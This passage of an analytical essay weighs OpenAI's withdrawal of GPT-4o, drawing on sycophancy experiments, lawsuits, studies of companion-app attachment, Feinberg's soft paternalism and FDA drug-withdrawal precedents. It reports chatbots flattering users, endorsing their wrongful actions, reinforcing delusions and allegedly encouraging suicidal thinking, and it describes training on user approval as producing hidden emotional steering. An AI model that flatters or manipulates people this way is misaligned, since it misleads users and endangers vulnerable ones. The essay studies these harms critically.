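- No human clinician checked the scores. Keeman and Keeman cite earlier research in which apologetic wording strongly affected how automated judges rated safety.
- The scoring tool belongs to Keido Labs, a company that Michael Keeman founded, and nobody independent had validated it.
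- The users were scripted, so they could not react to a bad reply by arguing, leaving or becoming more upset.
- GPT-5-mini was one of the smaller models of its generation. GPT-4o's subscribers could move to larger models, which may have done better.
- GPT-4o came in several versions in the API, and the one in the test may not have matched the one in ChatGPT.

More importantly, none of the 14 scenarios involved a user with delusions, and every conversation ended after ten messages. The study is useful evidence that GPT-4o was worse at noticing when someone was in danger, but it can't show what GPT-4o does over months with someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him.

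### Lawsuits and reported cases

The lawsuits are mostly about those longer and more extreme conversations. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted twelve cases in the San Francisco proceeding in February, one fewer than the Journal counted. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

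A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Strict product liability applies even to a company that was not careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside those rules. The families say OpenAI chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this is a design defect. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the company's legal responsibility as still unsettled on 1 December.

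State governments have also sued, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged.

The hardest thing to establish in an individual case is what the chatbot caused. In its defence against Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Even if that is true, other replies may have made things worse.

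It is also hard to tell how much of the harm is specific to GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law described the proceeding as arising from that model, but one of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, and that it romanticised death and did not end the conversation. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ordinary accounts in February, so those replies almost certainly came from a newer model. If the allegations are accurate, newer models can fail seriously too.

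The Human Line Project, a victims' support group, had collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026, and said most involved GPT-4o. These cases are a good reason to investigate the model, but they do not establish a rate of harm. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many people used GPT-4o, for how long, and how many would have become deluded anyway.

The number of users matters because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, so most cases would probably involve it even if it were no more dangerous than any other model. In an invented example, an older model has 250 cases among 500 million users and a newer one has 50 among 20 million. The older model accounts for five-sixths of the cases, but its rate is 0.5 per million users, compared with 2.5 for the newer one.

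It is just as hard to know how many cases the group has missed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in spring 2025. If every case reached the Human Line Project, its 300 cases would amount to less than one per million users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be 350,000 people out of 500 million. Many of them would have been ill even without ChatGPT, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. The number of people whose delusions a chatbot caused or worsened could lie almost anywhere between 300 and 350,000.

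### The harm of taking a model away

Withdrawing a model can hurt people too. Some of the best evidence comes from Replika, an AI companion app whose maker abruptly changed how the companions behaved in 2023. Keeman and Keeman summarise a Harvard Business School study of Replika's users, about 37% of whom described their companion as a partner. Users reported more satisfaction with that relationship than with most of their human ones, including close friendships. After the change, they described loss, betrayal and emotional harm. Zhu and colleagues later found grief-like reactions and reduced trust when a companion's behaviour changed, and compared this to a breakup.

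Soulmate, another companion app, shut down in 2023. The researcher Jaime Banks surveyed its users around that time and found reactions ranging from indifference to grief.

These findings make it hard to dismiss the distress of GPT-4o's users as a performance for social media. OpenAI's help document, as quoted in To Vima, said that losing a familiar experience could feel "frustrating or disappointing", which was probably a serious understatement for some people. But people also grieve when they leave relationships that were bad for them, so the users' grief doesn't show that they would have been better off keeping the model. Reports of grief also don't show how many people suffered lasting harm. It is not publicly known whether the removal led to any suicides, as Lampret had feared.

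Unlike Soulmate's users, GPT-4o's users also kept their old conversations and could continue with a successor. That was no substitute for people like Mimi, but it may have made the change easier for others.

### A worked comparison

To weigh these harms and benefits, suppose that 500,000 people still use GPT-4o, and that OpenAI must decide whether to keep it for another year or move them all to a newer model. The rates below are invented. A user counts as "harmed" if the model causes something as serious as a suicide attempt or a psychotic breakdown, and as "helped" if it prevents something equally serious.

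In the table, GPT-4o harms one user in 5,000 during the year, or 100 people, and helps one in 10,000, or 50 people. The newer model harms half as many, which is roughly what OpenAI's results would suggest if harm falls in proportion to bad replies. It helps 30 people rather than 50 because some users don't confide in it. The table uses both 10 and 100 for the number of people harmed by the loss of GPT-4o itself.

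| Outcome over one year | Keep GPT-4o | Withdraw it, and the loss harms 10 | Withdraw it, and the loss harms 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed by conversations | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmed by the loss | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Helped | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Helped minus harmed | −50 | −30 | −120 |

Withdrawing GPT-4o spares 50 people from harm but deprives 20 of help, a net gain of 30. It is therefore the better choice only if losing the model seriously harms fewer than 30 people. With these numbers, that threshold is a rate of 6 in 100,000. Keep4o's survey of 604 people was too small to detect a rate that low, since even a perfectly representative survey of that size would probably not include a single case.

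The comparison also depends on GPT-4o's rate of harm, which is invented here. If the model harmed only 20 people a year and its successor harmed 10, withdrawing it would prevent 10 harms but still deprive 20 people of its help. Keeping GPT-4o would then be better even if nobody suffered seriously from losing it. OpenAI's published percentages can't rule this out because they compare the two models without measuring how often either one harms somebody.

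The case for withdrawal is stronger over a longer period, because losing the older model harms people once, while keeping it does extra harm every year. If the loss harmed 100 people and the other figures stayed the same, withdrawal would have prevented more harm than it caused after a little over three years. And if OpenAI was going to retire GPT-4o eventually, keeping it for another year would mostly have postponed the harm of losing it. The delay would be worthwhile for those users mainly if OpenAI used it to make the loss easier, for instance by giving longer notice and helping people who were struggling.

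OpenAI may be able to estimate the missing rate. It tracks the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and in October 2025 it put that share at 0.15% in a given week, or 750 people among 500,000 typical users. The company could measure how this share changed after GPT-4o's retirement on 13 February 2026, both among people who had used the model and among similar subscribers who had never chosen it. A rise only among GPT-4o's former users would suggest that the retirement had hurt people. The comparison would miss anyone who cancelled their subscription and stopped using ChatGPT, and they may have been among the worst affected.

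## Whether an attached user chooses freely

Soft paternalists think interfering with a risky choice is justified only if the choice is not informed or voluntary enough. Critics of GPT-4o think this is true of its most devoted users' choice to keep using it, since some of them say they can't do without the model. The users answer that people can love something without losing their judgment. Deciding between them requires a standard for when a choice is voluntary enough and evidence about how a warm, flattering chatbot affects its users.

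### Feinberg's sliding standard

The philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out such a standard in *Harm to Self* (1986). He describes a perfectly voluntary choice as one made by a competent person who knows the relevant facts and likely consequences, and whom nobody is coercing or manipulating. The person also isn't exhausted, drunk, in pain, depressed, enraged, short of time or acting on impulse. Hardly anyone chooses like this, so Feinberg asks only whether a choice is voluntary enough that others should not interfere. How voluntary it must be depends on what could go wrong.

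Feinberg's standard for treating a choice as voluntary rises with the gravity and probability of the harm. If a man is about to put cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, a friend might mention it but should not stop him. If he is about to put arsenic on his eggs, the friend must stop him and find out whether he knows what it is. If he fully understands, Feinberg would let him go ahead. The standard also rises when the harm is irreversible, because nobody can correct a mistake about whether someone really chose to die.

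A user whose conversations with GPT-4o could end in a suicide attempt therefore has to meet a higher standard than one who risks only some wasted evenings. The standard is hard to set for most users because the worst outcomes are irreversible but seem to be rare.

Feinberg separates voluntariness from good sense. He thinks it unreasonable to skip a seat belt because it is a nuisance, but competent people do so voluntarily. An outsider can often judge how likely a harm is and whether there is a safer way to get the same thing, but it is much harder to judge how much that thing is worth to someone else. OpenAI could therefore make Mimi's choice better informed by telling her that a newer model is safer. It could not hold her to a stricter standard just because it valued a relationship with a chatbot less than she did.

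### Ignorance, distress, delusion, dependence and manipulation

Subscribers who kept GPT-4o until February 2026 did not know that OpenAI officials reportedly found its harms hard to contain, but that ignorance doesn't necessarily make their choice involuntary. Feinberg follows Aristotle in distinguishing people who choose in ignorance from people who choose because of it. Someone who would have kept the model even knowing the risk chose in ignorance, but not because of it. The way to find out who would have kept it is to tell people the risk and see what they do.

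*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes many users who attributed ChatGPT's flattery to its training, and many who thought OpenAI had designed it to keep them coming back. But a user can believe either explanation and still miss the flattery in a conversation about their own marriage.

Distress can temporarily cloud a user's judgment. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models became more sycophantic when a message had emotional content, so people may get the most flattery when they are least able to discount it. Even so, Feinberg doesn't think suffering always invalidates a choice. A bad headache is a reason to postpone signing a contract, but a person with a headache can still voluntarily take an aspirin. A sad man who opens GPT-4o because it cheers him up may be choosing just as voluntarily.

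The case for stepping in is clearest when a user is delusional. A man who believes GPT-4o has confirmed that his neighbours are spying on him wrongly thinks the chatbot is a reliable source, so he hasn't knowingly accepted the risks of its flattery. The possible harm is also grave.

Dependence is a harder case. Feinberg says that someone who starts taking heroin without knowing it is addictive has not voluntarily accepted the risk of addiction. Knowing the bare fact may not be enough either, and he suggests that talking to advanced addicts might help. But if the person fully takes in the danger and still wants the drug, Feinberg counts the choice as voluntary. He says much the same of many weak-willed acts, such as lighting another cigarette while knowing one shouldn't.

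A choice can be voluntary even if the person may later regret it. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Richard Arneson imagines young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older smokers tend to wish they had never started. If their choice is voluntary enough, a soft paternalist has no grounds to stop them. Likewise, a soft paternalist could not justify taking GPT-4o away from an informed adult on the grounds that she may one day regret the years she spent with it. But if she already wants to stop and asks OpenAI to lock her out after an hour, as Odysseus asked his sailors to tie him to the mast, OpenAI is carrying out her own decision when it does so.

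Feinberg's examples of manipulation are subliminal messages and suggestions planted under hypnosis, which bypass a person's judgment entirely. Flattery from a chatbot is a less obvious case because the user can read every word, but the user can't see why training favoured those words. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* objects to this kind of hidden emotional steering because it treats people as behaviour to be managed rather than as rational decision-makers. OpenAI could have caused such steering without intending to, just by training a model on what users liked.

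### The argument from manufactured preference

This suspicion about training leads to a general argument against taking users' wishes at face value:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval, so the model became good at producing replies that people like.
2. People who receive such replies for months tend to want to keep the model, whether or not it is good for them.
3. Therefore a user's wish to keep GPT-4o is poor evidence that it is good for that user.

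Suppose a model helps half its users and harms the other half. If 80% of the users it helps and 40% of the users it harms want to keep it, then a user who wants to keep it has a two-in-three chance of being one it helps. If the model pleases both groups equally, and 80% of each want to keep it, that chance is one in two, the same as for any user picked at random.

The argument is a bigger problem for Mill than for Feinberg. Mill relied partly on people's choices as evidence of what suits them, and a model trained to please its users weakens that evidence. Feinberg thought people should decide for themselves because their lives belong to them, whether or not they decide well. To persuade him, a critic would have to show that the model damaged a user's ability to choose, not just that it influenced what the user wants.

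Even if a user's wish to keep GPT-4o doesn't by itself show that the model is good for them, that is no reason to think it is bad for them. The same argument applies to GPT-4o's successors, since their training also rewards replies that users like. If the argument holds, the satisfaction of people who moved to GPT-5 doesn't by itself show that GPT-5 is good for them either.

### Whether people prefer flattery that misleads them

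In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people favour flattery even when it makes their judgment worse. They found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

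In the live chats, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Many participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a human. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery affected their judgment just as much.

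These findings support the argument from manufactured preference, because people approved more of the chatbot that was worse for their judgment. But the other chatbot was harsh. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint) explains that both chatbots in the live experiment were GPT-4o with different instructions. One treated the user's actions as reasonable, and the other treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Almost anyone would rather go back to the first. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

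In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

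The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants who discussed personal matters with the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people, but they had come to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this comparison seems to explain much of the difference in satisfaction.

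The choice experiment complicates both sides' arguments. The 500 participants had not spent months growing attached to the flattering chatbot, so it had not created their preference. It made them feel understood, which most people already want. But those who chose it didn't do so for the quality of its advice, and nearly half of the participants chose something else.

### Wanting a model more and liking it less

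Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but addicts may crave a drug they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for a mild form of this in chatbot users. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, by altering the numbers it computes while it writes a reply. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

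After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. Moderately warm versions appealed to people most, and the most effusive version put them off. Using a warm version for a month had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health.

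Kirk and colleagues used the sadness as their measure of wanting and sorted participants by how their wanting and liking changed:

| | Wanted the AI more over time | Wanted it less, or no more |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more over time | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less over time | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The worrying group is the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this pattern. When people discussed emotional topics with the warm version, there was one extra person for every 11.

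This is the best experimental evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people want to keep using it after the pleasure fades, but it is weaker evidence of addiction. One in 23 is only about four percentage points, so most of the people in the worrying group would probably have shown the same pattern with a cold chatbot. Sadness also increased mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people are sad to lose many things they don't crave. The largest group liked the AI more and wanted it more, which is how an ordinary attachment develops.

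### Heavy users of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and dependence. They also collected 4,076 survey responses from users. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people showed most of the signs rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations.

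The researchers also ran a randomised trial of GPT-4o, reported in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,539 people to use it for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and 981 finished. The trial had nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. After a week, average emotional dependence was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. By the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more.

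The trial can't show that heavy use causes dependence. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. More surprisingly, in the randomized part of the trial, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed, given the same amount of daily use. That comparison probably makes the engaging voice look better than it was, because people also talked to it for longer, 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35.

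The heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with GPT-4o. Together, the studies suggest that a small minority of users are strongly dependent. They do not show how often the chatbot made people dependent and how often it attracted people who were already lonely.

### Attachment is not incompetence

Defenders of the attached user can point out that the object of every attachment helps to create it. People want to keep a friend because the friend is kind, and children learn to love the music their parents play. If a preference were suspect whenever its object had helped to produce it, almost all preferences would be suspect.

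A critic can answer that friends sometimes disagree, and that no company has tuned them on millions of ratings. That difference is real, but restaurants and novelists also work hard to please, and people still choose them freely. A better test, based on Feinberg's question about ignorance, is whether the preference would survive if the person learned how it came about. If a user hears how GPT-4o was trained, reads about the deaths and delusions in the lawsuits, and still wants the model, the preference is her own, however it began. It is not her own if she would be horrified to learn that the model praises nearly everyone's business plan.

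Adults also don't have to prove that they are competent before others leave them alone. Feinberg would presume that an act is involuntary only if people hardly ever choose it voluntarily, such as a man chopping off his own hand, and even then he would not make the man prove otherwise. By contrast, more than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment preferred a flattering chatbot, so that preference alone doesn't show that a user is incompetent.

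### What users said they had lost

Another reply is that many people wanted GPT-4o for their work. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o, made by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025, around the time of the first removal. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% described relying on the model for work, 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and 6.3% described both. Another 59% fitted none of the study's ten codes.

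Almost half of the posts about work also expressed attachment. One user, for example, called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business. Users therefore don't divide cleanly into professionals who choose rationally and lonely people who don't. Still, the posts about work describe losses that have little to do with flattery, such as prompts and routines that someone had spent months refining. In Wu's larger study, too, the style and quality of GPT-4o's replies were almost as common a reason for keeping it as the relationship.

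Lai also examined what turned private disappointment into a demand for rights. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights or fair procedure, compared with 14.9% of the others. Of the 31 posts with openly coercive words such as "forced", 16 (51.6%) used that language. Posts that mentioned a lost choice were about as likely as the others to express grief or betrayal. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

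Lai presents this as an association, not as proof that the loss of choice caused the protest. Part of the association may reflect vocabulary, because someone who complains that a company took away a choice is already close to talking about rights. But the result suggests that some users objected to how OpenAI treated them as well as to losing a companion.

These posts can't show whether the people who wrote them were competent to choose. Competence depends on whether a person understands the risks, can apply them to their own life, and can change their mind for a reason. A user who writes that she can't stop crying may understand the risks fully, while a man with a fixed delusion may write a calm, well-argued post about consumer rights. People also choose what to show the public and exaggerate for an audience, and those the model harmed most may not have posted at all. The most desperate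 posts therefore don't prove impaired judgment, as critics who quote them claim, and the most eloquent ones don't prove sound judgment, as supporters claim.

### Who could be covered by soft paternalism

Soft paternalism gives OpenAI good grounds to override the choice of a user who shows signs of psychosis or is in immediate danger of suicide, for as long as the emergency lasts. It also applies to people who don't know the risks, but the remedy for them is to explain those risks.

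That argument doesn't apply to most of the people who protested. It doesn't cover someone who needs GPT-4o for work, or an attached adult who understands the risks and wants to continue. Kirk and colleagues' evidence doesn't justify treating everyone in their worrying group as unable to choose freely, but even if it did, more than three-quarters of the participants were outside that group.

Removing the model for everyone also goes further than Feinberg's reasoning allows. His bystander stops the man with the arsenic to find out whether he understands the risk, and has to let him go if he does. OpenAI retired the model without giving users a chance to show that they understood. The company could reply that it can't interview hundreds of thousands of people, and that the standard should be high because suicide is irreversible. Those points support stricter conditions on access. They would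 support withdrawal if most of the remaining users were deluded or otherwise unable to choose. That is possible, since the fee and the submenu had already filtered out casual users, but nobody has published evidence of it.

OpenAI can still defend the removal on other grounds, such as danger to third parties or its own refusal to take part in harm. It could also accept hard paternalism. Arneson thinks Feinberg was wrong to rule that out absolutely, because some interferences limit people's freedom very little and do them a great deal of good. His example of a small interference is a seat belt law. Losing GPT-4o was perhaps that minor for a subscriber who slightly preferred its prose, but it was not for Mimi.

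## What drug withdrawals show

Patients have also fought to keep products that were injuring some of the people who used them. In two well-documented US cases, a drug company stopped selling a medicine because of rare, serious side effects, then brought it back through a restricted-access programme, which supplies a risky product only to people who meet conditions such as enrolment, warnings and monitoring. A third medicine never went back on general sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published counts of the injuries in all three cases, which is why much more is known about these drugs than about GPT-4o.

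### Alosetron

Irritable bowel syndrome causes abdominal pain and disturbed bowel habits. Severe cases can cause incontinence and keep people from daily activities. On 9 February 2000 the FDA approved alosetron, which Glaxo Wellcome sold as Lotronex, for women whose main symptom was diarrhoea. Four people in the trials had developed ischaemic colitis, damage to the intestine from reduced blood flow, but it cleared up when they stopped taking the drug.

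Worse cases appeared once alosetron was on sale. By 1 June the FDA had eight reports of ischaemic colitis and seven of serious complications of constipation, which can include a blocked or ruptured bowel. Its outside advisers agreed on 27 June that doctors and patients had to know about the dangers, so Glaxo Wellcome sent warning letters and a leaflet for patients. By 10 November, reports had risen to 49 cases of colitis and 21 of constipation complications, according to the FDA (2000). Ten of these 70 patients had needed surgery and three had died.

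On 28 November FDA officials and Glaxo Wellcome discussed whether to restrict alosetron (Lotronex) or withdraw it, and the company announced a complete withdrawal the same day. Many patients wrote to the FDA to protest. Janet Woodcock, who headed the agency's drug centre, replied in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (2000) that the FDA had offered the company a restricted programme instead. So the women who had done well on the drug lost it because the company chose to withdraw it, not because the FDA insisted.

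*Bowel drug to go back on market* recounts how they kept up the pressure with letters, e-mails, phone calls and public testimony. In early 2001 the FDA and the company, by then part of GlaxoSmithKline, began discussing a return. In an open letter to patients, *Lotronex Information* (2002), the FDA distinguished people with severe disease who had already done well on the drug from people who had never taken it. Many new patients would have mild symptoms and would run a serious risk for a modest benefit. Nobody knew which patients were most likely to have complications, so the agency considered everyone who took the drug to be at risk. OpenAI did not distinguish between existing and new users when it restored GPT-4o to all paying subscribers.

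The FDA approved alosetron's return on 7 June 2002. It was the first drug the agency had let return after a safety withdrawal, according to California Healthline's *FDA Allows Irritable Bowel Syndrome Drug Lotronex to Return to Market*. The FDA restricted it to women with severe irritable bowel syndrome who mainly had diarrhoea and whom conventional treatment had not helped. The FDA (2002) noted that fewer than 5% of cases are severe, and that only some of those involve mainly diarrhoea. Doctors had to enrol with the maker, declare that they could diagnose the disease and manage the complications, and have each patient sign an agreement about the risks.

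Critics thought this was far too weak. Public Citizen, a consumer group that had petitioned the FDA to ban the drug, objected that nobody would check the doctors' declarations or track patients, and that the manufacturer would run the programme itself. Senior members of the FDA's advisory committee warned of more deaths (Moynihan, 2002, *Alosetron*, British Medical Journal).

Far fewer people took alosetron after it returned to the market. About 275,000 had taken it in 2000, but only 9,365 did in the first year or so of the new programme, according to Wolfe's *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, given to an FDA committee on behalf of Public Citizen. Wolfe added that a fifth of the prescribing doctors had not enrolled in the programme and that a fifth of the patients didn't meet all the criteria.

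Serious harm fell too, mostly because so few people were taking the drug. *Ischemic colitis and complications of constipation associated with the use of alosetron* (2010) covered 29,072 patients up to June 2008 and found 0.95 cases of colitis for every 1,000 years of treatment, about the same rate as before the withdrawal. The fee and the submenu probably reduced harm from GPT-4o in a similar way, by limiting how many people used it.

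The cases after the return were milder, however. No patient with either complication died or needed surgery or a transfusion, and all improved after promptly stopping the drug. The absence of deaths proves little, because fewer than one would be expected even at the earlier fatality rate. Two of the 84 colitis cases reported by March 2002 had been fatal, and Tong, Nicandro and colleagues (2013), in *A 9-year evaluation of temporal trends in alosetron postmarketing safety*, counted only 29 cases in the nine years after the return. The absence of surgery is better evidence, because 11 of the 84 earlier patients had needed an operation.

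The FDA loosened the restrictions in 2016 and, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*, removed them in 2023. The agency explained in *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* that reports of harm had stayed stable and that it did not expect use to rise, because patients had other treatments. Lewis suggests that worries about safety and legal liability helped keep use low after 2002. If so, the programme probably also deterred some women the drug would have helped.

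### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord that can leave people severely disabled. It is an antibody, given by infusion every four weeks, that keeps certain immune cells out of the brain. It reduced relapses by 66% compared with a placebo. In November 2004 the FDA approved it early, based on one year's results, and required the maker, Biogen Idec, to continue its trials.

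Three months later Biogen Idec suspended sales. According to the FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)*, two people in the longer trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables, and one had died. A third case, also fatal, was then found in a patient with Crohn's disease. The company re-examined its trial participants and found no more cases. In March 2006 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back, and it returned in June for people who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them. FDAnews (2006) reported that the FDA acknowledged there would be more deaths.

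The programme under which natalizumab returned, called TOUCH, was much stricter than alosetron's. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* and Jones and Katz, in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, describe its main steps:

1. The patient, the doctor, the infusion centre and the pharmacy all enrol.
2. The patient has a brain scan before starting, so that doctors can later tell PML from multiple sclerosis.
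3. Staff complete a checklist with the patient before every infusion. If any answer raises concern, they may not give the drug until the doctor specifically permits it.
4. If the centre doesn't return the checklist, the company normally sends no more of the drug for that patient.
5. The doctor evaluates the patient after three months, after six, and every six months from then on, and has to reauthorise the treatment twice a year.

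Serious harm still rose, because many more people took the drug and took it for longer. In August 2008, the agency's *Information for Healthcare Professionals* reported two new cases in patients who had taken natalizumab without other drugs that affect the immune system. By January 2012 there were 201 cases among about 96,600 patients worldwide. By June 2016 there were more than 664 among 152,500, according to *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason for natalizumab*. At the 20% death rate that paper gives, about 130 of these patients would have died.

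But the monitoring showed who was in danger. In 2006 the FDA could not name any factor that raised an individual patient's risk. Compulsory enrolment then gave it reliable counts of both the cases and the patients at each stage of treatment, as Hughes (2011), in *Changes in the Incidence of PML in Tysabri-treated Patients*, explained. Risk turned out to rise with the length of treatment and with earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system. In January 2012 the agency added a third factor, antibodies to the virus that causes PML. The FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012) gave these estimates for patients who have the antibodies:

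| Time on natalizumab | PML cases per 1,000, no earlier immunosuppressant | PML cases per 1,000, earlier immunosuppressant |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 months | Under 1 | 2 |
| 25–48 months | 4 | 11 |

Patients can now make very different decisions about natalizumab, because their risk of a brain infection caused by the JC virus depends on their antibodies to that virus. The risk is about 1 in 10,000 for someone without the antibodies and 1 in 113 after two to four years of treatment for someone with a high level of them, according to Glenn, Berger and McEntire (2025), *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*.

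It is less clear how much harm TOUCH itself prevents. Jones and Katz closed their presentation of the FDA's experience with the programme by asking "Does it really help?" *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises it for not making doctors report antibody results. Restricted access has still become common. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require it, and by May 2023, 59 drugs or drug classes had extra conditions such as patient registries or certified prescribers. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* gives that count and describes the evidence on whether such programmes work as mixed.

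### Cisapride

Cisapride, a treatment for severe night-time heartburn, went on sale in 1993. By the end of 1999, according to the FDA (2000), there had been 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms in people taking it, including 80 deaths. Its maker, Janssen, had already revised the label several times. The drug was withdrawn in 2000 and never returned to ordinary pharmacies.

Doctors knew much more about who was in danger from cisapride than they did about alosetron or natalizumab when those two drugs returned to the market. Janssen Pharmaceutica (2000) told doctors in its withdrawal letter that about 85% of the cases occurred in patients with known risk factors. Some doctors had prescribed cisapride to these patients anyway, so knowing whom a product endangers doesn't protect those people unless something stops them from getting it.

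Cisapride also had smaller benefits to weigh against its risks. Most people with heartburn could change their habits or take drugs that reduce stomach acid, and even bad heartburn rarely disables people as multiple sclerosis does. In *Cisapride*, Richter told doctors that the withdrawal would be a challenge but that alternatives existed.

Even so, Janssen kept cisapride available to some patients. It announced the withdrawal in March, stopped selling the drug in July, and asked doctors to review each patient's treatment in the meantime. Patients for whom every standard treatment had failed could apply to a research programme, which required heart tests before and during treatment and approval from an ethics board. About 1,000 patients obtained cisapride after the withdrawal, according to Public Citizen. Wolfe wanted such a programme for alosetron, although he thought the drug should not be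 on sale. OpenAI had no equivalent programme for the few users who might have had a strong reason to keep GPT-4o.

### Asking for a drug and being owed one

Patients got alosetron back by persuading its maker and the FDA. They could hardly have forced either, because US law gives patients very little claim to a drug.

In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), terminally ill cancer patients wanted laetrile, a substance derived from apricot stones that the FDA had not approved. A lower court had ruled that the usual tests of safety and effectiveness made no sense for terminally ill patients. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the law made no exception for them, and that a drug is unsafe even for the dying if its potential to injure is not offset by a possible benefit. The Court was interpreting a statute and did not decide whether patients had a constitutional right to the drug.

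*Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007) tested that question. Abigail Burroughs had died of cancer at 21 after trying to get experimental drugs, and her father founded a group to campaign for access. The group claimed that terminally ill patients had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed only the first stage of human testing. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the claim two to one, but the full court rejected it eight to two, finding no such right in the nation's history and traditions. The group had asked only that the government let willing companies sell the drugs. Flanigan's argument for letting patients choose their own medicines also covers only sales by willing companies.

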